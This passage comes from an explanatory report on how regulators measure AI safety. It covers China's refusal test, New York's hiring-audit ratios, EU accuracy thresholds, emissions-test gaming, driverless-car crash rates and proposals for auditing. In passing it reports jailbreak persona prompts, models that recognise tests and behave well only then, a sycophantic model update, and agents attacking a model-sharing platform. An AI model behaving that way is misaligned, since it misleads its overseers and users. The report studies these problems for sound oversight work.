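This makes a successful filing better evidence than a self-reported 90%, but it also repeatedly shows companies what the regulator looks for. Specialised agencies now coach companies for the test, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in 9to5Mac's *Apple Intelligence will be tested with 2,000 questions it must not answer* (2025). The headline merges two tests, since the 2,000 questions test the content of answers and the 95% refusal rate applies to a separate question bank.

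### How Chinese models do on other tests

*Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China's AI-Generated Content Regulations* (Cui, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies had filed 663 models by 1 December 2025. The regulator publishes successful filings but not their scores, so outsiders have to run their own tests.

Cui and colleagues gave 20 Chinese and foreign models 2,303 questions in Chinese. Most of the questions came from a collection published by Fudan University and the China Electronics Standardization Institute, two of the organisations that drafted the official requirements. Five of the 11 foreign models met the compliance threshold. Claude 4.5 scored 98.3%, and Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 98.0%. Foreign developers probably had not trained their models for a Chinese filing, so ordinary safety training may be enough to pass much of this test. Chinese models had their largest advantage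 on questions about the constitution and socialist core values, and their smallest on questions about commercial violations.

The study also shows how the choice of grader can affect whether a chatbot meets a legal pass mark. When GPT-5.4-nano graded 249 answers alone, it agreed with the majority of three legal experts 94.4% of the time but caught only 59% of the answers they considered non-compliant. The published figures imply that it caught 13 of 22 and wrongly flagged about 2% of the acceptable answers. At those error rates, a chatbot that broke the rules in 13% of its answers would have a measured rate of 9.6% and pass. Twenty-two violations are too few for a precise estimate, but a company whose grader made such errors could report a false pass in good faith. Three graders that had learned from expert corrections caught 21 of the 22.

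Refusal rates looked worse in *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025), which used a benchmark based on the same official list of risks. The researchers work for China Unicom, a telecoms company that helped to draft the 2024 requirements. DeepSeek-R1 refused 67.6% of the risky questions and DeepSeek-V3 refused 59.8%, far below the 95% in the official test. No model in the comparison refused more than 78%. Yet DeepSeek was on the regulator's list of filed services by the end of March 2025, according to Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025).

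DeepSeek's filing may still have been accurate. The filed service may have included filters that the tested models lacked, and a company's own question bank may contain more obvious cases. Despite the low refusal rates, Zhang and colleagues found harmful content in none of R1's replies and 0.43% of V3's. R1 refused 94% of the questions about political values but only 32% of those about discrimination, where a model can often give a harmless answer.

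Results under attack also depend on the subject of the requests. Cui and colleagues added instructions telling the models to take on a dangerous persona and never refuse. The Chinese models' average compliance score fell from 97% to 91%, while the foreign models' fell from 89% to 61%. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports the reverse for openly malicious requests. Under a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of them, compared with 8% for American models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* notes that the US government ran the models on its own machines instead of using DeepSeek's service, so any filters in that service did not affect the results.

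These results are consistent with Chinese developers concentrating on the subjects their regulator cares about most, but they don't establish it, because the studies used different models, questions and attacks. They also don't show how well the test serves the government's own aims. *Controlling information in the age of AI*, a report by Reporters Without Borders, found that three Chinese chatbots strictly followed official positions on the political system and territorial claims. The Chinese government counts departures from those positions as a safety risk, so by its standards the rules may be working well. A regulator elsewhere that wanted to know whether a chatbot protects its users' health would learn little from the fact that the chatbot had passed this test.

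### New York City's impact ratio

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers software that scores or selects job applicants. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias each year and publish a summary of the results. The central figure is the impact ratio, the selection rate for one group divided by the rate for the group with the highest rate.

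Suppose a tool screens 600 men and 400 women, and passes 180 of the men and 84 of the women to the next stage. The selection rates are 30% and 21%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.21 ÷ 0.30, or 0.70. Under a rule of thumb in federal guidelines from 1978, a selection method with a ratio below 0.8 may be discriminatory. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.70 has met the duty to publish, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

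If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This ratio can be perfect even when there is a large difference between the groups. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and 250 of each score above the median, but the 100 highest scores all belong to men. The impact ratio is 1.0, but if the employer interviews only the top 100, no woman gets an interview.

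Most employers, however, have published no ratio. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants that a tool is used.

An employer may be obeying the law even if investigators find no audit. It may not use such software, or it may consider its software exempt, because the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion, and employers make that judgement themselves. It may have posted the report where the investigators didn't look. Or it may have commissioned an audit, disliked the ratio and decided that a fine was less risky than publishing evidence for a discrimination suit. These cases look the same to someone checking the website, so the study could not calculate a compliance rate.

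The few published ratios may also be unrepresentative. If only employers with good results publish them, the average published ratio will look better than the average for all tools in use, even if every auditor calculates the ratios correctly.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city enforced the law. The responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The city's telephone helpline also misdirected three quarters of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools. The law's weakness so far has therefore been that nobody reliably finds out which employers must produce the ratio, more than that employers manipulate it.

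### Thresholds that companies choose in the European Union

The EU's AI Act applies its accuracy requirements to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in education, law enforcement and some medical devices. Article 9 requires companies to test these systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. Article 15 requires an "appropriate level of accuracy", but neither article gives a percentage.

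In the AI Act, accuracy means more than the share of correct answers. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) explains that the European Commission has defined accuracy as a system's capability to perform the task it was designed for. The provider, usually the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, chooses the metrics, justifies them in its technical documents and sets the acceptable level. It must also report accuracy for relevant groups of people. In most cases the provider assesses its own compliance, although some products need approval from an outside body.

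The choice of metric can decide which product seems acceptable. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues use the example of an app that claims to detect melanoma with 99.8% accuracy. If 20 people in 10,000 have melanoma, an app that tells everyone they are healthy makes 20 mistakes and is 99.8% accurate. Another app that finds 19 of the 20 cancers but wrongly flags 500 healthy people makes 501 mistakes and is 95% accurate. A provider that required 99% accuracy would accept the first app, which finds no cancers, and reject the second. Requiring an app to find at least 90% of cancers would reverse that choice.

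Setting the threshold in advance prevents a provider from testing a system and then declaring whatever score it got to be good enough. The provider can still choose an easy metric or a low threshold.

The Act doesn't explain what makes a threshold "probabilistic". One natural reading is that it limits the chance of an error and takes account of the size of the test. For example, a provider might commit to showing with 95% confidence that its app misses no more than 5% of melanomas. By the rule of three, it would need to test the app on about 60 melanomas without missing any. With only 15, even a perfect result couldn't rule out a miss rate of nearly 20%.

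Technical standards are meant to supply some of the missing detail. European standards bodies are working on one for accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2, covering how to select, measure and validate metrics. Companies don't have to use it, but once the EU formally adopts it, those that follow it will be legally presumed to comply. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found no adopted standards, guidelines or court decisions on what "appropriate" accuracy means. They expect the standard to prescribe a procedure and leave the hard choices, such as how many missed cancers are acceptable, to providers and eventually to the authorities.

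An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists, such as education and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety laws. Until the duties apply, the authorities will have no cases, and there will be no evidence of whether providers set demanding thresholds or ones that their systems already meet.

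### What carmakers did with emissions tests

Until 2017, European carmakers measured a new model's official carbon dioxide emissions in a laboratory, on a fixed cycle of about 20 minutes with gentle acceleration. The rules allowed them to prepare the car in ways that lowered the result, such as starting with a fully charged battery and measuring air and rolling resistance in favourable conditions. Each reduction helped the company meet its legal target.

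*From Laboratory to Road* (2016), a report by the research organisation the International Council on Clean Transportation, compared the official figures with fuel records from about a million cars. Cars emitted about 9% more carbon dioxide on the road than in the official test in 2001, and 42% more in 2015.

The official average CO2 emissions of new cars in the EU fell 29% between 2001 and 2015, from about 170 grams per kilometre to about 120. Adding each year's gap between test and road emissions gives a rough estimate of emissions on the road, which fell only 8%, from about 185 grams to about 170. Some of the gap came from preparing cars for the test, and some came from fuel-saving technologies that work better in a laboratory than on the road. Tuning a chatbot on the regulator's questions could open a similar gap between its test results and its behaviour in use.

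Volkswagen wrote software that recognised an emissions test and turned the pollution controls up while the test lasted. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of selling diesel cars that, in normal driving, emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide contained the software. Issues in Science and Technology describes this as adapting to the test instead of the rule's objective. The lawful preparation did that too, but Volkswagen also broke the rule, because American law explicitly banned devices that defeat emissions controls.

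More of the usual laboratory tests would not have exposed either problem. Researchers at West Virginia University found the excess pollution in 2014 by fitting measuring equipment to cars and driving them on ordinary roads. Two Volkswagens exceeded the American limit by 5 to 35 times. A BMW mostly stayed within it, which showed that a diesel car could come close to meeting the limit in real driving.

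In September 2017 the EU added a road test for nitrogen oxides to its approval process for new car models. The laboratory limit for diesel cars was 80 milligrams per kilometre, but earlier diesels built to that limit had emitted about seven times as much, or roughly 560 milligrams, on the road in the council's tests. The road limit was at first 2.1 times the laboratory limit, or 168 milligrams, and the EU later tightened it. Roadside measurements have since found much lower emissions from cars approved under the new test. The road test is still a proxy, though a much closer one than the laboratory test, because it allows only certain temperatures, altitudes and driving styles.

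It also did little about carbon dioxide, for which the EU introduced a more realistic laboratory test and, from 2021, fuel meters in new cars. The European Commission's first results, published in 2024, showed that petrol cars emitted about 24% more than their official figures and diesel cars about 18% more. Plug-in hybrids emitted about three and a half times their official figure, largely because drivers charged them less often than the test assumed. A hybrid's laboratory figure could therefore be correct for the assumed charging pattern and still be far below the car's emissions on the road.

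### When a legal proxy fails

A law that uses a number as a proxy for safety can fail even if everyone obeys it. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, calls a rule misspecified when it relies on a proxy that doesn't achieve the rule's purpose. A rule can be under-inclusive, missing conduct it should cover, or over-inclusive, covering conduct it shouldn't.

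Sometimes the technology changes after a law passes. In 1992 the US Congress required makers of digital audio recorders to pay royalties on each machine. Congress expected digital tape to become common in homes, and the law's definition of a digital recording excluded music stored on a computer's hard drive. Portable MP3 players later copied music from hard drives, so a court ruled that the law did not cover them, though it acknowledged that this would "effectively eviscerate the Act".

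In other cases someone exploits the gap. A 1967 treaty barred the United States and the Soviet Union from placing nuclear weapons in orbit. The Soviet Union then developed missiles that would enter an orbital path but come down before completing a circuit, so they were technically never in orbit.

If China's test were meant to prevent harm to users, it would be too lenient, because a chatbot can fail every question about danger to health and still pass. Its refusal rule might also be too strict, since DeepSeek-R1 fell far short of 95% on a similar test without giving a harmful answer. In practice, Local Law 144 covers too few tools because employers can decide that their own fall outside it. Volkswagen's cheating was mainly a failure of enforcement, since the law clearly banned its software but the official test couldn't detect it.

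These cases suggest that a legal proxy is least reliable when improving the number is easier than reducing the harm and the company controls the test conditions. A chatbot developer who writes the questions, chooses the grader and tunes on the results meets both conditions. TC260 recommends updating the question banks every month, which helps keep the rule from going out of date. But if the company also writes the new questions, the updates do little to stop it from choosing convenient ones.

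### The case for a fixed number

An article in *Issues in Science and Technology* argues that oversight should specify how decisions are made rather than set a target number, and that every major evaluation framework should expire unless somebody shows that it still works. An expiry date seems wise, but giving up fixed numbers would make the rules less clear. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* cites the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer, who compares a speed limit of 55 miles per hour with a rule to "drive safely". Some people drive safely at 60 and others dangerously at 50, but drivers can follow the speed limit and police can enforce it consistently. The paper accepts that this benefit often outweighs the drawbacks of an imperfect fit.

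New York's experience supports Schauer's point, although the vague part of its law is the scope, not the ratio. An employer can dispute whether its software "substantially" assists a decision. It would have a harder time disputing coverage if the law applied to every tool that ranks applicants.

A published number also helps outsiders test systems themselves. The Chinese requirements list the risks and the percentages, so researchers could build their own tests and compare the results with the official thresholds. Nobody can yet do this in Europe, where the law requires "appropriate" accuracy and two providers of similar systems may choose different metrics and both comply.

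The strongest evidence for fixed limits also comes from cars. In 1970 the US Congress required cuts of about 90% in the main exhaust pollutants within roughly five years, although carmakers had no proven way to achieve them. The companies protested and won some delays, but by 1975 most new American cars had catalytic converters, which turn much of the pollution into less harmful gases. A law that only required cars to be "appropriately clean" would probably have led to slower progress and more lawsuits.

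Laboratory tests for the exhaust limits measured the same gases that people breathed in the street, an advantage that a chatbot's pass rate lacks. Carmakers could still exploit the test's driving cycle, but a converter that removed carbon monoxide in the laboratory generally removed it on the road too.

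## Counting harm after release

Since any of the five premises can fail, a regulator may prefer to count the people a product hurts instead of using test scores. These injuries happen in real use, so the count doesn't depend on whether behaviour in a test carries over or whether a model can recognise a test. The drawback is that people must be hurt before there is anything to count. Counting also requires assumptions, which are much easier to satisfy for driverless cars than for chatbots.

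### What an incident rate needs

A useful incident rate needs a definition of the event, a way to detect it, a count of use (the denominator) and a comparison with what would have happened without the product. Suppose a chatbot maker reports that 40 users came to serious harm last year. The regulator has to know what the company counts as serious, how it learned of the 40, how many cases it missed, and whether it has 100,000 users or 100 million. Some of the 40 might have come to the same harm without the chatbot. The chatbot may also have kept other people safe, but they would not appear in incident reports.

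Driverless cars come closest to meeting all four needs. A crash happens at a definite time and place, the car's sensors record it, the company knows how far its cars have driven, and the police keep records of crashes by human drivers in the same cities.

### How far a car must drive to show that it is safe

Even with these advantages, rare harms take a very long time to measure. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show, with confidence C, that they are at least as safe as human drivers:

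n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(R)

Here n is the number of miles and R is the chance of driving one mile without a death. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so R is 0.9999999891. For 95% confidence, n is about 275 million miles, which matches the rule of three. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far.

That is the minimum, because it assumes a perfect record. If the cars were 20% safer than people, they would need about 11 billion miles, or 500 years with the same fleet, to have an 80% chance of proving it. The closer the cars are to human performance, the longer it takes to prove a difference. The human death rate, which was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994, also changes over time. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not use deaths in test-driving to demonstrate safety before release. Measuring more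 common events takes far less driving. To show that it matches the human rate of reported injuries, a fleet would need to drive 3.9 million miles without one.

Commercial fleets have since grown much larger. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, almost exactly the distance in the calculation. But that distance would be enough only if nobody had died in a crash involving its cars, and Waymo's main results combine deaths with serious injuries. Waymo also changed its technology while accumulating those miles, and the figure of 1.09 covers all American roads, including motorways and country roads.

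### From disengagements to crashes

Before there were enough crashes to compare, many people judged driverless cars by their disengagements, which happen when a safety driver takes control because of a technical failure or another concern. The California DMV (2026), which issues testing permits and publishes companies' disengagement reports, reported that permit holders drove more than 9 million miles on the state's roads in the year to November 2025.

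A disengagement does not itself injure anyone, and a company can greatly influence how many it records. Suppose its drivers take over once every 1,000 miles. If it moves the tests to quiet suburbs or tells the drivers to wait a little longer before intervening, the figure might improve to once every 5,000 miles with the same software. The company also has to decide whether a driver took over for safety or for convenience. A careful company could therefore report a worse figure than a reckless one.

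California rewrote its autonomous vehicle rules in April 2026, which the California Assembly Transportation Committee (2026) calls the most significant update since 2018. Transport Topics' *California Advances New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* reports that a draft replaced annual disengagement reports with reports of particular incidents. Companies must now provide data on system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking, according to CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*. Hard braking is still a proxy for harm, but sensors can measure it without anyone having to determine why the driver intervened.

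Crash rates come closer to measuring harm. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in four urban areas from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's cars had 64 relevant crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval about 60% to 75%), and its rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower.

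The study provides almost no evidence about deaths. Human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have had about one fatal crash over 50 million miles, and would have had none about a third of the time by chance. Waymo's zero is therefore consistent with either a very safe fleet or one about as safe as human drivers.

Waymo's own researchers also found fewer crashes in a peer-reviewed 2025 comparison covering 56.7 million miles, with the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo's latest figures show about three crashes with serious injuries or deaths, compared with about 58 expected under its human benchmark. Insurance claims, which don't depend on police or federal crash reports, show a similar pattern. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design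 Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison over 25.3 million miles in which claims for bodily injury were 92% lower than for the general driving population and 90% lower than for recent cars with modern driver assistance, so the age of human-driven cars explains little of the gap.

### Disputes over the human baseline

Both sides of the comparison involve judgement. Until June 2025, driverless car companies had to report almost any contact to the federal government, including a car scraping its underside on a car park entrance. People often don't report far worse accidents. Teoh and colleagues therefore read each company's account of a crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They excluded the crashes that didn't meet this test, which were 78% of the 736. Their result depends on the judgement of three researchers, a weakness it shares with any grading.

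The companies also wrote the accounts of the crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to apply a similar test to crash reports from all operators. In 512 reports, the company had named a police agency in a separate field of the form, but the model classed 237 of those crashes as not worth reporting because the written account never mentioned the police. Human readers may have missed crashes in a similar way. But even if Teoh and colleagues had missed as many crashes as they counted, Waymo's rate would still be 37% below the human one.

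The human figures vary even more. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a benchmark of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues give 1.27. Part of the difference is a correction for crashes that people don't report. Waymo assumes that the police never hear of 32% of injury crashes, so it divides the recorded rate by 0.68. Doing the same to the IIHS figures explains nearly the whole difference in two cities but not in San Francisco:

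| City | IIHS human rate (injury crashes per million miles) | IIHS rate ÷ 0.68 | Waymo's benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.96 | 1.95 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.54 | 2.49 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 1.87 | 6.71 |

The rest of the San Francisco gap probably comes mostly from geography. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, although Waymo's cars drove mainly in the city itself. Waymo weights its benchmark towards the streets where its cars drive most, which tend to be busier. This adjustment is sensible, but it means a statistical model chosen by the company has a large effect on the result. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco. The IIHS figures imply 76% fewer injury crashes, and only 35% fewer crashes of all kinds.

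Some mismatches favour Waymo. Nearly half of its crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of the human ones, so the human baseline probably includes more fast driving. Many driverless cars also have nobody inside to injure. Among the more serious crashes that Jang examined, someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless ones and 66% of the human ones. For driverless cars with people in them, the share was 44%. Empty cars therefore accounted for about 42% of the apparent difference in severity, but they can't explain the lower number of crashes.

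Choosing a baseline also means deciding how much safety people deserve to expect. The average for human drivers includes drunk and distracted ones, so it is an easier standard to meet than that of a sober, attentive driver. Teoh and colleagues point out that beating this average doesn't make a car "safe".

These disputes cast much more doubt on the size of Waymo's advantage than on its existence. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that companies have to report crashes but not miles. Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage in full, so the disputes can't be settled for its competitors. Harm can also go undetected when a company reports a crash incompletely. In 2023, a car run by Cruise, another operator, dragged a pedestrian whom a different vehicle had knocked into its path, and Cruise failed to report the crash fully.

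### Why chatbots are harder to count

Chatbot conversations are normally private, and any harm that results may occur weeks later. It may appear in a hospital record, a bank statement or a coroner's report that never mentions the chatbot. The company has the conversation but may not know what happened afterward, and a hospital that treats the user hasn't seen the conversation. Relatives sometimes connect a death to a chatbot conversation, but they are much less likely to make that connection for a bad investment or a lost friendship.

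The cause of a harm is usually open to dispute as well. In the United States, about 14 people in every 100,000 die by suicide each year. If a chatbot had ten million users who were typical of the population, about 1,400 of them would die by suicide in a year even if it had no effect. If it raised the risk by 5%, about 70 more would die. The yearly total would commonly vary by about 37 in either direction through chance alone. Users may also be younger, lonelier or more unwell than the general population. Even a complete count of the deaths would therefore not show whether the chatbot had caused any of them.

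Only the company knows how many people use the product, how often, and for what. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) says that private companies hold most of the information about how AI systems perform after release. Outsiders can estimate the number of users from surveys, but not the number of conversations about overdoses.

AI agents may be easier to monitor in some respects. If an agent deletes a customer's database, the event has a time, an owner and usually a log. But somebody still has to report it, and companies again keep secret how many tasks agents complete without trouble.

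### When reports double but risk falls

Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, uses the term "denominator problem" for the habit of counting AI harms without counting the opportunities for harm. The number of reports depends on three quantities:

reports = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms reported

Suppose a regulator receives 100 reports about a chatbot one year and 200 the next. Any of the following could be true:

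| Situation | Conversations | Harms per million conversations | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 10 million | 100 | 10% | 100 |
| The chatbot became more dangerous | 10 million | 200 | 10% | 200 |
| People reported more of the harm | 10 million | 100 | 20% | 200 |
| More people used it | 20 million | 100 | 10% | 200 |
| It became safer but much more popular | 40 million | 50 | 10% | 200 |

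In the last row, the risk per conversation has halved while the number of reports has doubled. A newspaper that printed only the number of reports would mislead readers about the chatbot's design. But twice as many people have been hurt, so a health service planning for the consequences would be right to worry.

Only one driverless car company publishes its full mileage, so Santoro is too generous in considering driverless cars the one field where the problem largely doesn't exist. In hiring, almost every Fortune 500 company uses software to track applicants, but nobody knows how many hiring decisions AI affects. In medicine, people don't agree on what to count. For example, 20 patients at a hospital might come to harm in a month during stays that involved AI. If the software produced 200,000 outputs that month, doctors responded to 4,000 recommendations, and 1,000 patients had AI active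 somewhere in their care, the harm rate would be 0.01% per output, 0.5% per recommendation or 2% per patient. A supplier would prefer the first because it is the lowest. Santoro adds that none of these rates shows whether the AI caused the harm, because that would require a comparison with similar patients treated without it.

### What companies have to report

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, such as deaths, serious damage to health and breaches of fundamental rights. They normally have 15 days after learning of an incident, or 10 if someone has died. The duty applies only if the provider finds a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, so the provider is the first to judge its own responsibility. Santoro expected these rules to take effect in August 2026, but the EU has postponed its duties for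 high-risk systems, so few such reports are likely before December 2027. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay.

American states have started by requiring reports of disasters. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to report "critical safety incidents" to its emergency services office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition covers events such as an injury caused by a developer losing control of a model. It would probably not cover the death of one user after months of unhealthy conversations. New York's similar law, which takes effect in January 2027, requires reports within 72 hours.

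Another Californian law concerns more everyday harm. From July 2027, operators of companion chatbots must report to the state each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. If the number rises, the chatbot may have more users, more of them may be in distress, or it may have become better at detecting distress. Santoro's complaint that no current reporting effort has solved the denominator problem applies here too.

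NIST held three workshops and reviewed 87 papers for *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), and found that the people who would do the monitoring don't yet have settled methods. Participants said that trusted standards were lacking and that it was unclear what to measure. The term "AI incident" has no clear definition, and each public database of incidents uses its own criteria. One participant complained that incident monitoring depended heavily on news coverage, which would favour shocking cases over common ones.

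Information is also scattered. A company that supplies a model to other businesses may not know what their customers do with it unless those businesses share that information. The businesses may have promised not to, or the logs may contain personal data that they can't legally pass on. Privacy is a real obstacle, since the conversations that would reveal most about harm are often the ones people least want anyone to read. The NIST publication collects the views of practitioners and researchers, so it shows what they lack but doesn't measure how much harm goes unnoticed. Issues in Science and Technology further concludes that there is little evidence on whether tests before release remain accurate afterwards.

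### What drug regulators have learned

Drug regulators have collected reports of suspected side effects for more than half a century, and their main difficulty is that most side effects go unreported. In a 2006 review of 37 studies, Hazell and Shakir found a median under-reporting rate of 94%. A doctor may be too busy to send a report, or may not suspect the drug. A news story or a lawsuit can also sharply increase reporting. If the share of harms reported rises from 6% to 12%, the number of reports doubles even if the drug is no more dangerous than before.

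Analysts partly get around the missing denominator by comparing the mix of reports instead of the rate. If 2% of the reports about one drug mention liver failure, compared with 0.5% for other drugs, the drug deserves a closer look even if nobody knows how many people take it. Jang's study of crashes uses the same principle, and a regulator could apply it to reports about chatbots. The method can show that one chatbot attracts an unusual share of complaints about delusions, but not how many users develop them. A wave of publicity about delusions would also distort the result.

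Reports work best when the harm is rare and distinctive. Doctors noticed the damage from thalidomide partly because the birth defects were so unusual. The painkiller Vioxx raised the risk of heart attacks, which are common among older people, so an individual case gave a doctor little reason to suspect the drug. It stayed on the market for five years, until a randomised trial in 2004 found about twice as many heart attacks and strokes among patients taking it as among those taking a placebo. Many of the harms people fear from chatbots, such as depression, loneliness and bad financial decisions, are like heart attacks in that they are already common. A reporting system might catch a chatbot that gave a bizarre and dangerous recipe, but could easily miss one that made millions of people slightly more depressed.

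This is still a good reason to collect reports, because a regulator without them might miss both, but it does little to justify treating a low number of reports as evidence of safety.

### Checking test scores against later harm

Even if harm is hard to count, a regulator could count it once, carefully, to find out whether an easier test predicts it. The IIHS did this in 2011, when it compared its side-impact crash test ratings with real crashes. It found that when another vehicle hit the driver's side, drivers of cars rated "good" were 70% less likely to die than drivers of cars rated "poor".

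No major chatbot safety score seems to have passed a comparable check. The closest attempts, such as OpenAI's trial of GPT-5.6 Sol, compare test scores with replies in real use, not with injuries.

A proper check of whether safety scores predict harm would need scores recorded before release for many models or versions, and counts of a defined harm and of the relevant use after release. It would also need millions of users, as any trial of rare injuries does. If researchers missed some of the injuries, they would need far more data. For example, they would need about 20 times as many conversations if they found only 5% of the injuries.

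Each version would also need to have similar users. If doctors recommended the chatbot with the best self-harm score to their most vulnerable patients, it might have the most deaths among its users, and a simple comparison would make it look as if better scores led to more deaths. Companies could avoid this by assigning versions to users at random, or researchers could adjust for age, illness and the subjects people discuss. Adjusting for these would require linking private conversations to medical records, which few users have agreed to.

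## What regulators can require besides a score

A regulator that distrusts a score can demand other evidence without waiting for people to get hurt. Researchers have made five main proposals for what evidence to ask for or how to use it. The first four each support at least one of the five premises, and the fifth does not rely on a score.

| Proposal | Premises it helps with | Main cost | How it can fail |
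|---|---|---|---|
| Developers declare and justify their assumptions | All five, by exposing the weak ones | Expert time to review the justifications | Companies write vague statements that nobody can check |
| Outside testers use hidden questions and see internal records | The sample, the tuning and behaviour in use | Money, skilled staff and secure access | Testers come to depend on the companies they test |
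| Regulators use several metrics, each with an expiry date | The sample and pressure from the law | Repeated checks of the tests themselves | Companies advertise their best result |
| Fees and licences make it unprofitable to enter a bad product | Lucky results and pressure from the law | Fees, and control over what companies earn | Companies don't respond to the incentives as expected |
| Rules depend on the field of use, without benchmarks | None, because the rules don't need a score | Human supervision of decisions | Supervisors approve whatever the AI suggests |

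### Declared assumptions

The least burdensome proposal is to make developers state the assumptions behind their tests. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) propose that the law require developers to publish these assumptions, justify each one, and have outside experts review them. They wrote the paper at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI.

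Some safety tests check whether a model has dangerous abilities, such as hacking or helping to design a biological weapon. Testers give the model a proxy task, and if it fails, they infer that it can't do the dangerous one. This inference assumes that the testers have thought of every route to harm, that anything able to do the dangerous task can also do the proxy, and that the testers got the best performance out of the model. For example, testers might conclude that a model can't carry out a cyberattack because it failed to write a program that exploits a software flaw. They would be wrong if the model could find a ready-made program online.

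Predictions about the next model need further assumptions. Developers expect warning signs to appear before a dangerous ability does, early enough to stop training. Barnett and Thiergart know of no method for predicting whether there will be a gap between the two, or how long it will be.

A developer could declare the five premises behind a defect rate in the same way. In April 2025, OpenAI would have struggled to justify declaring that its tests covered every serious harm, because its staff had discussed sycophancy but had no deployment test for it. A declaration could have revealed to outsiders that this test was missing, though it would not have supplied one.

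Barnett and Thiergart argue that development should stop when a company can't adequately justify the assumptions behind its tests. They also believe that many of these assumptions can't be justified at present, especially for AI systems that might cause harm on their own initiative. Together, these positions would halt much of the work on advanced models, and a government should adopt both only if it wants that result. A milder rule would let the company publish its score but forbid it from citing the score as evidence of safety. Barnett and Thiergart think developers should probably run the tests even when they can't justify the assumptions.

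The most likely problem is that companies will justify their assumptions in vague terms. If every company declares that its prompts are "representative of expected use", reviewers learn nothing. A regulator can reduce this problem by asking for a measurement with each assumption, such as the share of last month's conversations that resemble at least one test prompt. Some justifications will have to stay confidential because a list of untested dangers could help an attacker.

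### Outside testers and what they need to see

An outside tester can check some assumptions directly by writing questions the company has never seen and by looking through the company's records to find out how many release candidates there were. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes regular audits of this kind for the companies with the most capable models. Auditors would examine the models' internals, training processes and governance records, interview staff, and choose their own metrics instead of confirming the company's.

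The proposal has four levels of assurance, which differ in how much the auditor takes on trust. Level 1 matches the best current practice. At Level 2, a near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors see more private information and assess the company as a whole. At Level 4, they could rule out any deception serious enough to matter, but Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. Even a good audit today could therefore miss deliberate deception by the company.

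Audit findings can also become misleading within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when an important condition is no longer met. Under that rule, findings from an early April 2025 audit of GPT-4o could have lapsed on 25 April, when OpenAI released an update that made the model sycophantic.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for giving outside evaluators access throughout development. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues that this could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents attacked a platform for sharing AI models, because the problem arose much earlier. It wants evaluators to work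 inside companies with the same access as employees. Apollo is trying to become such an evaluator, so it has an interest in the outcome, but its point about timing is sound. When a company reports a defect rate, early access would also let evaluators see how often the company had tuned the model on the test.

Deeper access may also help with models that recognise tests. Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluators need to look inside a model, because one capable of deception could behave well only when it detects a test. Methods for identifying such behaviour are still imprecise.

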